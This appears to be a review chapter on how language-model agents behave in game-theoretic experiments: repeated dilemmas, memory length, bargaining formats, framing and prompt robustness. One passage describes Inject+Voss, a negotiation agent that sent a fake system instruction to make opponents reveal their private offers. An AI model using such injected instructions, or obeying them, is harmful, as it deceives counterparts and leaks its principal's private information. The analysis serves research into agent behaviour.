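In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repetition with three other ways to make cooperation worthwhile. They tested six models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, and told every agent to maximise its own points. In the one-round versions, all of the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time in most of the games.

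For the repeated games, Tewolde and colleagues set d to 0.8 and showed the agents the last three rounds. In another condition, agents met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record, and sometimes also the records of the agents that partner had played.

The other two methods do not require repeated play. A *mediator* is a program that follows a public rule and can make an agent's decision for it. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A *contract* moves points between players depending on what they do. In *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector transfer 2 points to the cooperator, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is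 better whatever the other player does. The agents wrote the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

| Rules | Average payoff (0 if all defect, 1 if all cooperate) |
|---|---|
| One round | 0.07 |
| Repeated, same partner | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, with partner's record | 0.32 |
| New partner each round, with longer chain of records | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

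Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium with a mediator or a contract, and with repetition or the longer chain of records if d is high enough. The low scores for changing partners therefore come from how these models played, not from a limit in the rules. When a partner had defected in its last game, the models defected against it 80% to 100% of the time, even though the partner might have been punishing someone else. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Results from games with one fixed partner are probably too optimistic for predicting how agents will treat strangers in a market.

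In the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing d from 0.7 to 0.9 made no difference to cooperation between fixed partners. For these payoffs, theory predicts that cooperation can survive when d is above a threshold of 0.5. All the values tested were above it, so the result does not show that the models ignore the future. Testing whether models respond to d requires values on both sides of the threshold, as in Dal Bó's design.

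### More remembered history

A longer game usually gives an agent more history to look at, but game length and visible history can have different effects. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated them by varying how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, while keeping the other rules the same. It tested seven open-weight models in four games, each playing against copies of itself. The agents were told that the game had a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The paper describes the games as 500 rounds long but also gives 500 as the maximum. If each round really had a 1% chance of ending the game, the average game would last only about 100 rounds.

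Longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could remember two rounds and 21% when it could remember 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more whenever the agents had any memory. Tewolde and colleagues found no effect of memory in repeated games with a fixed partner, but they varied it only between two and four rounds, and most of the decline came with longer memories.

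A longer history also makes the prompt longer, which might confuse a model regardless of what the history contains. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the history at 80 rounds and replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so prompt length can't fully explain the earlier drop. But the invented records also made each agent's partner look more cooperative, and it is reasonable to trust such a partner more. The experiment shows that the models reacted to past defections, but it doesn't establish that they overreacted.

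Written reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in one game when it answered directly and 7% when it had to reason first. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning in the cooperative settings contained more language about the future, and they trained a small Mistral model on examples of such reasoning from the public goods game. Its cooperation rose in all four games, including from 35% to 100% at the longest memory in one it hadn't trained on. The researchers chose the examples for their reasoning and not for the final move, but 98% ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to think ahead or just to cooperate.

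These results matter for agents that keep full records of past dealings. A test that gives agents only a short memory could overstate how well two such agents will get along after months of contact, at least for models like the seven in Liu and colleagues' study, none of which was a frontier model.

### More steps of real work

"Longer" has a third meaning when people talk about AI agents: more steps in a single piece of work. An agent that spends a day fixing software may take hundreds of steps. A hundred rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma are a poor substitute for that work, because the two have little in common apart from the number of steps.

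Each round of a repeated game presents the same choice with the same payoffs. An agent that picks the wrong move by accident loses a few points and gets the same choice again. The main lasting damage comes from the other player's reaction, which can be severe if that player uses a grim-trigger strategy. In real work, later steps build on earlier ones, so a wrong number in step 3 can spoil everything that uses it. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently, and never corrects a mistake will finish 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). At the same error rate, it would make about one bad move in 100 rounds of a repeated game. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, but a repeated game doesn't measure how many, because it gives them nothing to repair.

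Forgetting is equally hard to observe in these games. Akata and colleagues' program sent the models the rules and the complete history before every move, and Affonso's did the same. Liu and colleagues limited what agents could see, but their program chose what to keep and copied it exactly. An agent doing real work often has to decide for itself what to write down, and it can lose an instruction or misread its own notes.

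Repeated prompts also hide drift, an agent's gradual movement away from its assigned goal, because a player given its goal again each round has little opportunity to drift. Falling cooperation may be a sensible response to an opponent's defections rather than drift. Long-running simulations such as Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a vending-machine business, come closer to testing these problems because the agent's earlier decisions determine what it has to deal with later.

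## Limiting language and communication

Suppose an item cost a seller 60 and is worth 100 to a buyer, and each knows only their own number. At a price p, the seller gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p, so their gains always add up to 40. A price of 75, for example, gives the seller 15 and the buyer 25. Talking can change whether they trade and how they divide the 40, but it can't increase the total.

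A researcher can keep these agents silent, let them exchange only numbers or fixed messages, let them write freely but make offers in a separate field, or let them converse. Each added freedom introduces another possible explanation for the price.

### Silence, numbers and fixed messages

In the silent version, each side writes down one price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, so an ask of 70 and a bid of 80 produce a price of 75. If the seller asks 85 against the same bid, there is no trade and the whole 40 is lost. Since neither side has persuaded the other, the ask of 85 must come from the seller's understanding of the rules, its guess about the buyer, or its aims.

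The buyer and seller can also take turns making offers. For example, a seller whose cost is 60 asks 95, the buyer offers 65, the seller comes down to 85, the buyer goes up to 72, and the seller asks 75, which the buyer accepts. A program can measure these moves exactly. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* scores a seller's opening by its ratio to cost, here 95/60 or 1.58, and a concession by the share of the remaining margin that the agent gives up. Dropping from 95 to 85 gives up 10 of the 35 above cost, or 29%. The program can also detect immediately if the seller accepts less than 60.

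Offers carry information too, so leaks can already affect the result at this point. A seller that opens at 62, for example, has nearly revealed its cost. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that in the house sale described earlier, sellers running on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini revealed their lowest acceptable price early even when they could send only numbers.

With fixed messages, an agent might choose between "offer", "accept" and "reject" and fill in the amounts. Albayaydh and Zhao compared such messages with free text in a task where two agents divided two goods, and each valued a different good twice as highly as the other. Splitting both goods evenly captures 75% of the possible value. Llama 4 Scout captured 76% when it reached a deal in free text and about 83% with fixed messages, while the smaller Llama 3.1 model stayed at about 75% either way. The format therefore changed one model's behaviour,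 as well as how reliably a program could score it. Scout may have done better with fixed messages because they list each good separately, which may draw attention to the better trade.

A strict format can also cause failures. In another of Albayaydh and Zhao's tasks, three agents had to agree on an identical division of five jobs using only a rigid data format, and they succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts. The researchers suspect both the format and the difficulty of the problem, but they could not confirm the cause because they had kept no transcripts.

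### Cheap talk

Suppose the seller can also write "I can't go below 80," even though this is false. Economists call such a message *cheap talk* because it costs nothing to send and binds no one, so the seller can still accept 75 a moment later. An offer of 80 is different if the buyer can accept it and hold the seller to it.

A self-interested buyer has little reason to believe a seller who says "80 is my limit", because a seller with a cost of 20 would gain just as much by saying it. Cheap talk works better when interests coincide. Two agents who only want to meet can rely on "I'll be at the north gate", since neither gains by lying. In bargaining, interests coincide only in part. Both sides want a deal but disagree about the price, so "I'd like to settle this today" is easier to believe than "80 is my limit".

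Researchers can use cheap talk to test whether an agent responds to words alone, by checking if a message changes its choice in a game where the message should have no effect. Messages can also make outcomes worse. In GT-HarmBench, a set of risky situations built on simple games, they increased crashes in Chicken, where a crash means that both players defect.

### Free text with a binding offer

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* combines free-text messages with exact scoring. Agents use one software tool to make offers, another to accept or reject them, and a third to send messages. A price counts only if it comes through the offer tool. The seller lists a price, then the two sides take turns for up to ten rounds. Either side can look up past prices or walk away. For a third of the 600 items in the tournament, the right result was no deal because no price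 could benefit both sides, as would happen if our buyer valued the item at 50.

Each of five models played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did best in both roles. It took 77% of the gain as a seller and 47% as a buyer. It also closed more than 95% of the deals that could benefit both sides, so it lost few sales by bargaining hard. Its opening price as a seller averaged about three times its cost. In our example, it would ask for about 182 and, with 77% of the gain, sell at about 91. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, keeping only 24% of the gain, and closed the fewest deals, 86%.

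The offer tool makes clear whether the two sides agreed, but persuasion and politeness can still affect the outcome. When no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of cases. The researchers can't tell whether o3's messages or its offers caused these sales, because agents could send messages in every game. The prompt also advised every agent to open aggressively and make its concessions smaller over time, so some of the difference between models may come from how well they followed this advice.

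Exact scores also let researchers train agents on the outcome. They first trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. This roughly doubled the models' share of the gain, and the improvement held against o3-mini, which neither had faced in training. But it also made some of them too selective about deals. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the 14B model went from closing 97% of the worthwhile deals to 49%.

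The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and a program rewards the better results. The 14B seller's deal rate rose to 99%, and its share of the gain fell back to 40%, about where it had started. This happened because the reward gives an agent a reason to close deals and almost no reason to avoid bad ones. In our example, selling at 75 earns 0.375 for the outcome, the seller's share of the gain, while walking away and selling at 55 for a loss of 5 both earn 0. Against o3-mini, the 8B seller agreed to a loss in 4% of the hopeless cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

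Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, suspect, as do Albayaydh and Zhao, that models concede easily because their training rewarded agreeableness. That is plausible, but the 8B seller became more willing to accept bad deals under a reward that took no account of politeness. Someone who only talked with the trained agent could easily mistake the effect of a badly designed reward for courtesy.

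### Unrestricted conversation

Without an offer tool, the seller might write, "I could see us meeting around 75 if you can collect it today," and the buyer might reply, "Sounds good, let me check." This could be a deal at 75 or no deal yet. If eight of ten negotiations end in a clear sale at 75 and two end like this one, the deal rate is between 80% and 100%, and the seller's average gain is between 12 and 15. If one model writes more vaguely than another, the scoring program can make one look like a better negotiator when they differ only in style.

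Much of the early work on language models accepted this ambiguity for the sake of realism. In LLM-Deliberation, from 2023, several parties negotiated over several issues at once, and each party had a private score so that researchers could grade the result. Albayaydh and Zhao report that the study found real negotiating ability in models of GPT-4's generation. They also report that a later attempt to reproduce it raised doubts about whether studies can be compared, because results can depend on the model and the software around it.

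NegotiationArena followed in 2024 with three games: buying and selling, dividing a sum, and exchanging resources. Its best-known finding is that an agent instructed to act desperate did better against GPT-4. *LLM Rationalis?* puts the gain from such behavioural cues at up to 20%. The result is odd because a self-interested seller should do the opposite. If a buyer writes that it will lose its job unless it gets the item, the seller should conclude that the buyer would pay more, and hold out for a high price. A seller that lowers its price instead may be responding to a plea for help, as its training probably taught it to do. This effect could not have appeared in a version of the game where agents exchange only numbers.

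The models in that study are now old, so Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, ran the same three games with models from late 2025. They focused on *anchoring*, the effect of an opening number on the final price. Across 100 games in which each model played itself, the correlation between the opening and final prices was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fits anchoring but doesn't establish it, because nobody assigned the opening prices at random and the same model chose both the opening and the reply, so its idea of a reasonable price could account for both. A cleaner test, which needs no language, would script the seller to open at 95 in half of the games and at 80 in the rest.

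### Warmth, dominance and a trick

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) collected far more evidence about style in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They ran a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over used furniture, a job contract and a rental contract. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmly pursuing one's own interests).

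Across all negotiations, including those that broke down, agents with warmer instructions earned more for themselves, reached agreement more often and left the other side more satisfied. Among completed deals, however, warmer agents earned fewer points in the contract negotiations, and dominant agents earned more. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that warmth helps agents by preventing breakdowns. For example, suppose two sellers each have an item worth 60 to them and gain nothing if talks fail. A warm seller who settles at 75 in eight of ten negotiations gains an average of 12 per negotiation, while a dominant seller who settles at 80 in five of ten averages 10, despite gaining more per completed deal.

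The figures for completed deals can mislead. A warm agent may reach agreement in difficult negotiations where a colder one would have failed, probably with small gains. These deals would lower its average even if it never did worse against the same opponent. The researchers also did not assign warmth at random, and people who thought to ask for empathy may have written better instructions in other ways. The association is strong across a huge number of games, but the games involved only one small model, and no agent met an opponent that remembered it.

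This result also seems to conflict with the poor performance of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose accommodating style as a buyer was associated with fewer deals. Both results can be right, because an agent can speak warmly without making generous offers. *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a competition entry that was instructed to act as a therapist, build rapport, and then use everything it learned to get as much value as possible. It did well at both closing deals and claiming value. An agent can be charming at a price of 90 or rude at 65, so a study that records only a general impression of the conversation will confuse tone with generosity.

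Free text also lets agents extract private information directly. An entry called Inject+Voss sent its opponent a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. It asked the opponent to list three offers, from its opening to its final one, and promised that the other side wouldn't see them. This is a *prompt injection*, text that a model mistakes for a legitimate instruction. If our seller replied that 62 was its final offer, the buyer could refuse anything higher and take 38 of the 40, though agents don't always act on what they learn. Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction.

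### When agreement isn't the outcome

Agents may reach a clear agreement that one of them cannot fulfil. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries negotiating tariffs and shares of trade in ordinary language. Nothing in the simulated economy changes until both sides sign terms that a program has checked. Even then, the exporter may lack the capacity to deliver, as if our two agents had settled on 75 but the seller had no stock.

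One agent, a language model prompted to reason step by step, reached agreement 75% of the time and finished with 57.1 on an index that combines growth, inflation, unemployment, the trade balance and critical supplies. An agent that also kept a record of how its past agreements had turned out, and a profile of each opponent, finished with 68.8. The agreement rate alone does not measure what happened after the agreements.

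Kong and colleagues describe TradeWar as a controlled benchmark "rather than a predictive economic simulator", and say the index is neither an estimate of welfare nor policy advice. They chose the formulas that turn trade into growth and inflation rather than estimating them from data. Their results can therefore support claims about which agent handles delayed consequences better in this environment, but not about what a tariff would do. It would take a separate test to show whether the same agent would do better in another environment.

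### Whether to remove the words

*LLM Rationalis?* tested what language contributes by running the house sale negotiation with and without it. The seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. Each model played itself 100 times, and the human figures come from an earlier experiment.

| Negotiator | Median price, numbers only | Median price, free text |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
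| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,000 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,000 | $226,300 |

Language made almost no difference to the price. This is some evidence that polite wording didn't cause GPT-4.1-mini's weak results as a seller, since it did just as badly without language. A trained readiness to agree could still have affected the prices it offered. Sellers on three of the four models often disclosed their lowest price in free text, against instructions. The comparison can't show that these leaks are harmless, because GPT-4.1-mini was already selling at its lowest price and a leak couldn't lower it further.

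In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) found larger effects with newer models. A buyer and a supplier bargain over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knows the likely demand for the product. When GPT-5-mini played both sides, removing messages raised the buyer's share of the gain from 41.9% to 51.3%. In our example, a shift of that size would lower the price from about 83 to about 79.50. With Google's mid-sized and largest models, removing messages shifted the gain towards the seller instead. Averaging across all the models could have shown little effect of language, because the opposite effects would partly cancel out.

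With or without messages, buyers got the smallest share when OpenAI's models played against themselves, a larger share with Google's models, and the largest with Alibaba's Qwen models. Numbers-only bargaining therefore predicted which family would favour buyers most, but not how a given model would divide the money.

Removing language from a simulation makes it much easier to identify why an agent acted as it did. If a seller gives in after receiving only numbers, no one has flattered it, begged it or tricked it with a false instruction. But agents in real use will meet all of these. In Anthropic's Project Deal, for instance, agents traded employees' real belongings in free text. A numbers-only game can't test whether an agent resists prompt injection, because the game has no text that could carry an injected instruction. This limitation is too serious to ignore when predicting negotiation,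 because persuasion is part of how negotiators reach a price and removing it changes the behaviour being studied.

Researchers can often avoid the choice by holding the offers fixed and varying the words. A scripted seller could ask 95, then 85, then 75 in every game, and send no message, a warm one, a cold one, or the false claim that 80 is its limit. If buyers accept 85 more often after the warm message, the message caused the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents asked more questions and that questions were associated with more deals, but a scripted seller can't use the answers, so studying this requires letting both sides talk freely. The researcher can still keep the binding offer field and run the same pairs again with the message tool switched off. That comparison would also show whether GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss because of what o3 wrote or what it offered.

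## Removing the story and context

Even when agents can't send each other messages, the researcher has to describe the game to them in words. The same Prisoner's Dilemma can appear as two firms setting prices, two hospitals sharing supplies, or a table of points. These different *framings* change the words and story but not the payoffs. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines two descriptions as equivalent if renaming the actions turns one into the other without changing any player's payoff for any outcome.

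Researchers reduce a game to its payoffs because a story gives an agent other reasons to act. "Betray your partner" has moral associations that "choose B" lacks. A role such as defence minister suggests how to behave, and a story about airlines may remind a model of real price wars. If only the payoffs remain, none of this can explain the choice. But language models have trained on textbooks in which a bare payoff table comes just before an explanation of why both players should defect, so the table itself may be a strong cue to defect.

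### The Name of the Game

The best-known human evidence on framing comes from Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*. They had American students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, calling it the "Community Game" for some and the "Wall Street Game" for others. Students cooperated about twice as often when it was called the "Community Game". People who knew the players failed to predict which of them would cooperate, and greatly underestimated the effect of the name.

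One explanation is that players infer from the name what behaviour to expect and what others will think acceptable. In the earlier formula for dictator games, this would change the norm c* but not γ, how much a person minds breaking it.

Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari ran a similar comparison on three older language models in 2024. One prompt described a business meeting between chief executives, and another described a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated in the business version and cooperated 99% of the time in the friends version, according to estimates Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues made from the published charts.

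In the business version of the other games, GPT-4 cooperated in 0% of Chicken games, 82% of Stag Hunts, and 100% of games in which cooperating always paid more, so its choices depended heavily on the payoffs. In the friends version, it cooperated at least 98% of the time in all four games. The story therefore changed how much the payoffs mattered, which is a larger change than a general push towards cooperation. However, the friends prompt mentioned compromise, which GPT-4 could have taken as an instruction.

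### From risk stories to bare payoffs

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested framing on a much larger scale. It started with 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways in which AI could cause harm. GPT-5.1 classified 604 of these as involving several parties whose choices affect one another, and matched each to every game that could plausibly describe it. This produced 1,816 pairs, about three per risk. GPT-5.1 then wrote a story for each pair, told from both players' sides and without game-theory vocabulary, and assigned payoffs between −10 and 10. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two rival defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment.

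GPT-5.1 also graded the stories on realism and on how well they fitted the intended game, and Cobben and colleagues kept the 1,535 that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both. A separate program found that the payoffs in 1,530 of these had the right order for their game, but it checked only the numbers, which the models don't see in the main test. To check the text, two members of the research team sorted 30 stories into the six games without seeing the payoffs, and they chose the same game for 26. That is good agreement on a small sample, but it doesn't show whether their choices matched the intended games.

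Fifteen models then chose an action for each side of every story. Averaged across models, the two choices produced the highest total payoff in 61% of stories. Both sides cooperated in 77% of Chicken stories and 47% of Prisoner's Dilemma stories.

Cobben and colleagues tested 14 of the models on a bare version without the stories, which showed only the payoffs and labelled the actions A and B. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players now defected, which is the Nash equilibrium, in 91% of games on average. The table shows seven of the models.

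| Model | Both cooperate, story | Both cooperate, bare | Both defect, story | Both defect, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% | 5% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0% | 9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

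Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were at opposite extremes in the stories but showed no difference in the bare game. The near-universal defection in *CoopEval*'s one-round games is therefore weak evidence about how the same models would act in a realistic setting.

The stories change more than the tone. In one, two psychiatrists decide whether to rush patients through the consent process for a drug trial. The payoffs cover only the psychiatrists' outcomes, but patients may be harmed if both cut corners. An agent that cares about the patients therefore loses a reason to cooperate when the story is removed. Some of the fall in cooperation may be a response to the different consequences rather than to the different wording.

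Cobben and colleagues avoided this problem in another condition, which kept the stories, including the patients, and added the payoffs as numbers. Across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points and the rate of socially best outcomes fell by 10.6 points. Making the decision look more like a game was enough to make the models more self-interested on average.

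Most of this shift came from the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, whose rates of socially best outcomes fell by 15 to 30 points. Grok moved in the opposite direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed when numbers appeared beside the story but always defected once the story was gone, so removing the story seems to have affected it more than adding numbers did.

### Chicken, with and without promises

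Removing the story made much less difference in Chicken, where the rate of socially best outcomes changed by 5 points or less for nine of the 14 models. This makes sense because a crash is the worst outcome for a selfish player as well as for the pair, so the payoffs alone already give that player a strong reason to swerve.

Adding a promise to the Chicken stories made crashes more common. Across six models, the crash rate rose from 6% to 26% when each agent was told that the other side had stated its intention to swerve, and to 38% when each was told that the other side had signed a binding contract to do so. Going straight is the best reply to someone who will certainly swerve, so pairs crashed when both agents responded sensibly to what they had read.

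The design partly caused these crashes. Each agent was told that the other had committed to swerve, but not that it had made the same commitment itself. If both contracts had been real, both agents would have had to swerve. The result is good evidence that models will exploit a one-sided promise, but it does little to show that contracts are dangerous. The contracts in *CoopEval*, which applied to both players, worked well.

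### Recognising the textbook game

Researchers disguise the prisoner's dilemma to keep models from repeating textbook answers. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the actions blue and yellow and never names the game or mentions a prison. This removes the most obvious clues, but a payoff table of 4, 3, 1 and 0 is still easy to recognise.

Adding a story can disguise a familiar game better than removing context does. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, models recognised tic-tac-toe much less often when the rules were presented as a story, yet they played about as well. Good play in a game they don't recognise is stronger evidence of reasoning than good play in one they do, although tic-tac-toe has no moral content for a story to change.

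Hiding the vocabulary doesn't reliably hide a social dilemma from a strong model. When Cobben and colleagues asked models to classify the games in their scenarios, GPT-5.1 was right 97% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 91%. Sonnet still cooperated as both players in 75% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, so being able to recognise the game doesn't by itself make a model defect. The classification test doesn't measure how often models think of the game without being asked.

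Another approach is to change a number that the textbook answer depends on. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses a guessing game in which two players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two-thirds of their average wins. The lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice. The usual textbook account starts with a random guess of 50 and repeatedly multiplies by two-thirds, giving 33, then 22, and so on.

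Trencsenyi and colleagues changed the range of allowed answers to 100–200. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the larger of their two models, gave fewer valid answers than Claude Haiku 3.5. They suggest that Sonnet had overfitted to familiar versions. The textbook procedure would produce this kind of error, because it starts at 150 and repeatedly takes two-thirds, giving 100 and then 67, which is outside the range.

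They also subtracted 100 from the new guesses and compared them with the old ones, but this comparison is less convincing because a model that reasoned the same way in both games would appear to have changed. One step of the textbook reasoning gives 33 in the original game and 100 in the new one, which becomes 0 after the subtraction.

### When the labels aren't neutral

The names of the actions can also decide the result. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four older open models play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against themselves. Three cooperated in every round when they had to answer with only an action, even though the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Removing the game's name or rescaling its payoffs made no difference, but replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect"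 with neutral labels ended the constant cooperation.

Even with neutral wording, however, the four models usually failed to come close to an equilibrium. In 48 neutrally worded games with random payoffs, the best model came close in 42% of games and Llama-3-70B in none. In the named Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama-3-70B went from constant cooperation to almost constant defection when asked to reason step by step before choosing. A researcher could report either result as the model's behaviour in a "bare" game.

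Even the labels "A" and "B" provide some context, because one comes first. In GT-HarmBench's coordination games, two agents succeed by picking the same option, and the first one listed is an easy choice to agree on. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order, success fell by 10.5 points on average.

### Changes that should make no difference

Even the format of a prompt can change a model's behaviour. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave each agent a persona, a short description of the character it should play, in this case a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. They wrote the persona as a plain paragraph, a descriptive list and a table, intending to keep its meaning the same. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as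 much as 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point.

In a later version of the work, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain paragraph and 23.0% with the descriptive list, a gap of 75.2 points. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced.

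| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game instructions | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the record of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The instructions came in standard, moralised and risk-focused versions. Surprisingly, moral language had less effect than the persona's format in three of the four models. Each condition had 30 games, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, including the 9.0 and 13.8 for Gemini.

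The effect was often larger when a model played against another copy of itself. Switching between the paragraph and the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents, compared with 75 against itself. A likely reason is that one early defection can provoke another, so a small difference in the first rounds grows. For DeepSeek, however, the effect was smaller against itself. An audit of one agent against a fixed opponent therefore can't establish how sensitive a pair of agents will be to the same change.

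Researchers may disagree about whether a list and a paragraph mean exactly the same thing. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number is a cleaner test, because standard game theory predicts no change at all. If λ is that number, the threshold for cooperation in a repeated game becomes

(λT − λR)/(λT − λP) = (T − R)/(T − P)

so λ cancels out. It cancels in the same way from the condition for a one-round defection by a player who puts some weight on the other's payoff.

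*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in five languages at ten values of the payoff scale λ, from 0.01 to 1,000. In 10,000 ten-round games, the models played two suspects under interrogation who tried to keep their penalties low. Depending on the scale, Grok 4.20 cooperated between 27% and 91% of the time, GPT-5.4 Nano between 44% and 68%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 between 37% and 45%. The models' cooperation rates often moved in opposite directions, so the average across all five varied by only 15 percentage points.

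The prediction of no change assumes that the agent cares only about the stated penalties. An agent that also has a fixed dislike of betraying its partner should cooperate more when the numbers are small, because a tiny penalty matters less to it than the betrayal. Grok did the reverse, mostly defecting at the smallest scales, so a fixed dislike of betrayal doesn't explain its behaviour. Han and colleagues can't separate the effect of the numbers' size from the effect of their formatting, such as whether they contain a decimal point.

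The scale of the penalties also changed how the models responded to instructions. When every penalty was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more after the line "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more after "You are cooperative", as expected, but Qwen and Grok did not. In a police interrogation, "cooperative" might suggest helping the police. That would explain some of the reversal, but not why it depended on the scale.

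Within each model, the scale effect varied by a factor of about two between languages. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the agent to maximise its reward. That contradiction, rather than the language, may explain any differences between their results and those from the other prompts.

### Changes that should make a difference

An agent that acts the same way under every description may be ignoring the situation, so consistency alone doesn't show that it is reliable. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel, November 2026) proposes *selective robustness*, which requires an agent's behaviour to stay stable when only the wording changes and to shift in a direction chosen beforehand when something relevant to the decision changes.

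The researchers tested this with a scenario in which the manager of Hospital A must either transfer a batch of emergency supplies to Hospital B or keep it. Hospital B's manager faces the same choice, and the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. In one version, a shared regional arrangement covers supplies at both hospitals, while in the other, each hospital has its own local arrangement. The researchers expected more transfers in the regional version, although the payoffs were identical.

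They combined the two arrangements with five kinds of context and four formats, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra about each combination ten times. In the table, "format" is the average change in the probability of a transfer when only the format changed, and "arrangement" is the increase in that probability from the local to the regional version. Both are in percentage points.

| Added context | Sol: format | Sol: arrangement | Terra: format | Terra: arrangement |
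|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 33.9 | 19.8 | 38.6 |
| Unrelated office details | 14.2 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| General facts about the manager's job | 27.9 | 51.1 | 30.6 | −2.1 |
| How the shortage procedure applies | 3.7 | 85.9 | 13.2 | 57.2 |
| A duty to follow that procedure | 3.9 | 92.0 | 15.0 | 77.1 |

With no added context, changing the format affected Sol's decisions as much as changing the arrangement between the hospitals did. Adding more text alone did not fix this. Sol's decisions were both stable across formats and responsive to the arrangement only when the context explained how the hospitals' procedure applied to the decision. None of the prompts included an instruction to transfer the supplies, even those that gave Sol a duty to follow the procedure.

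Terra responded to the same information, but its choices were still sensitive to the prompt's wording. When the manager had a duty to follow the local procedure, Terra's probability of transferring the batch was below 1% in three prompt formats and 89.9% in a fourth, which was a light paraphrase of the first. Testing only one of these prompts would not have revealed this difference.

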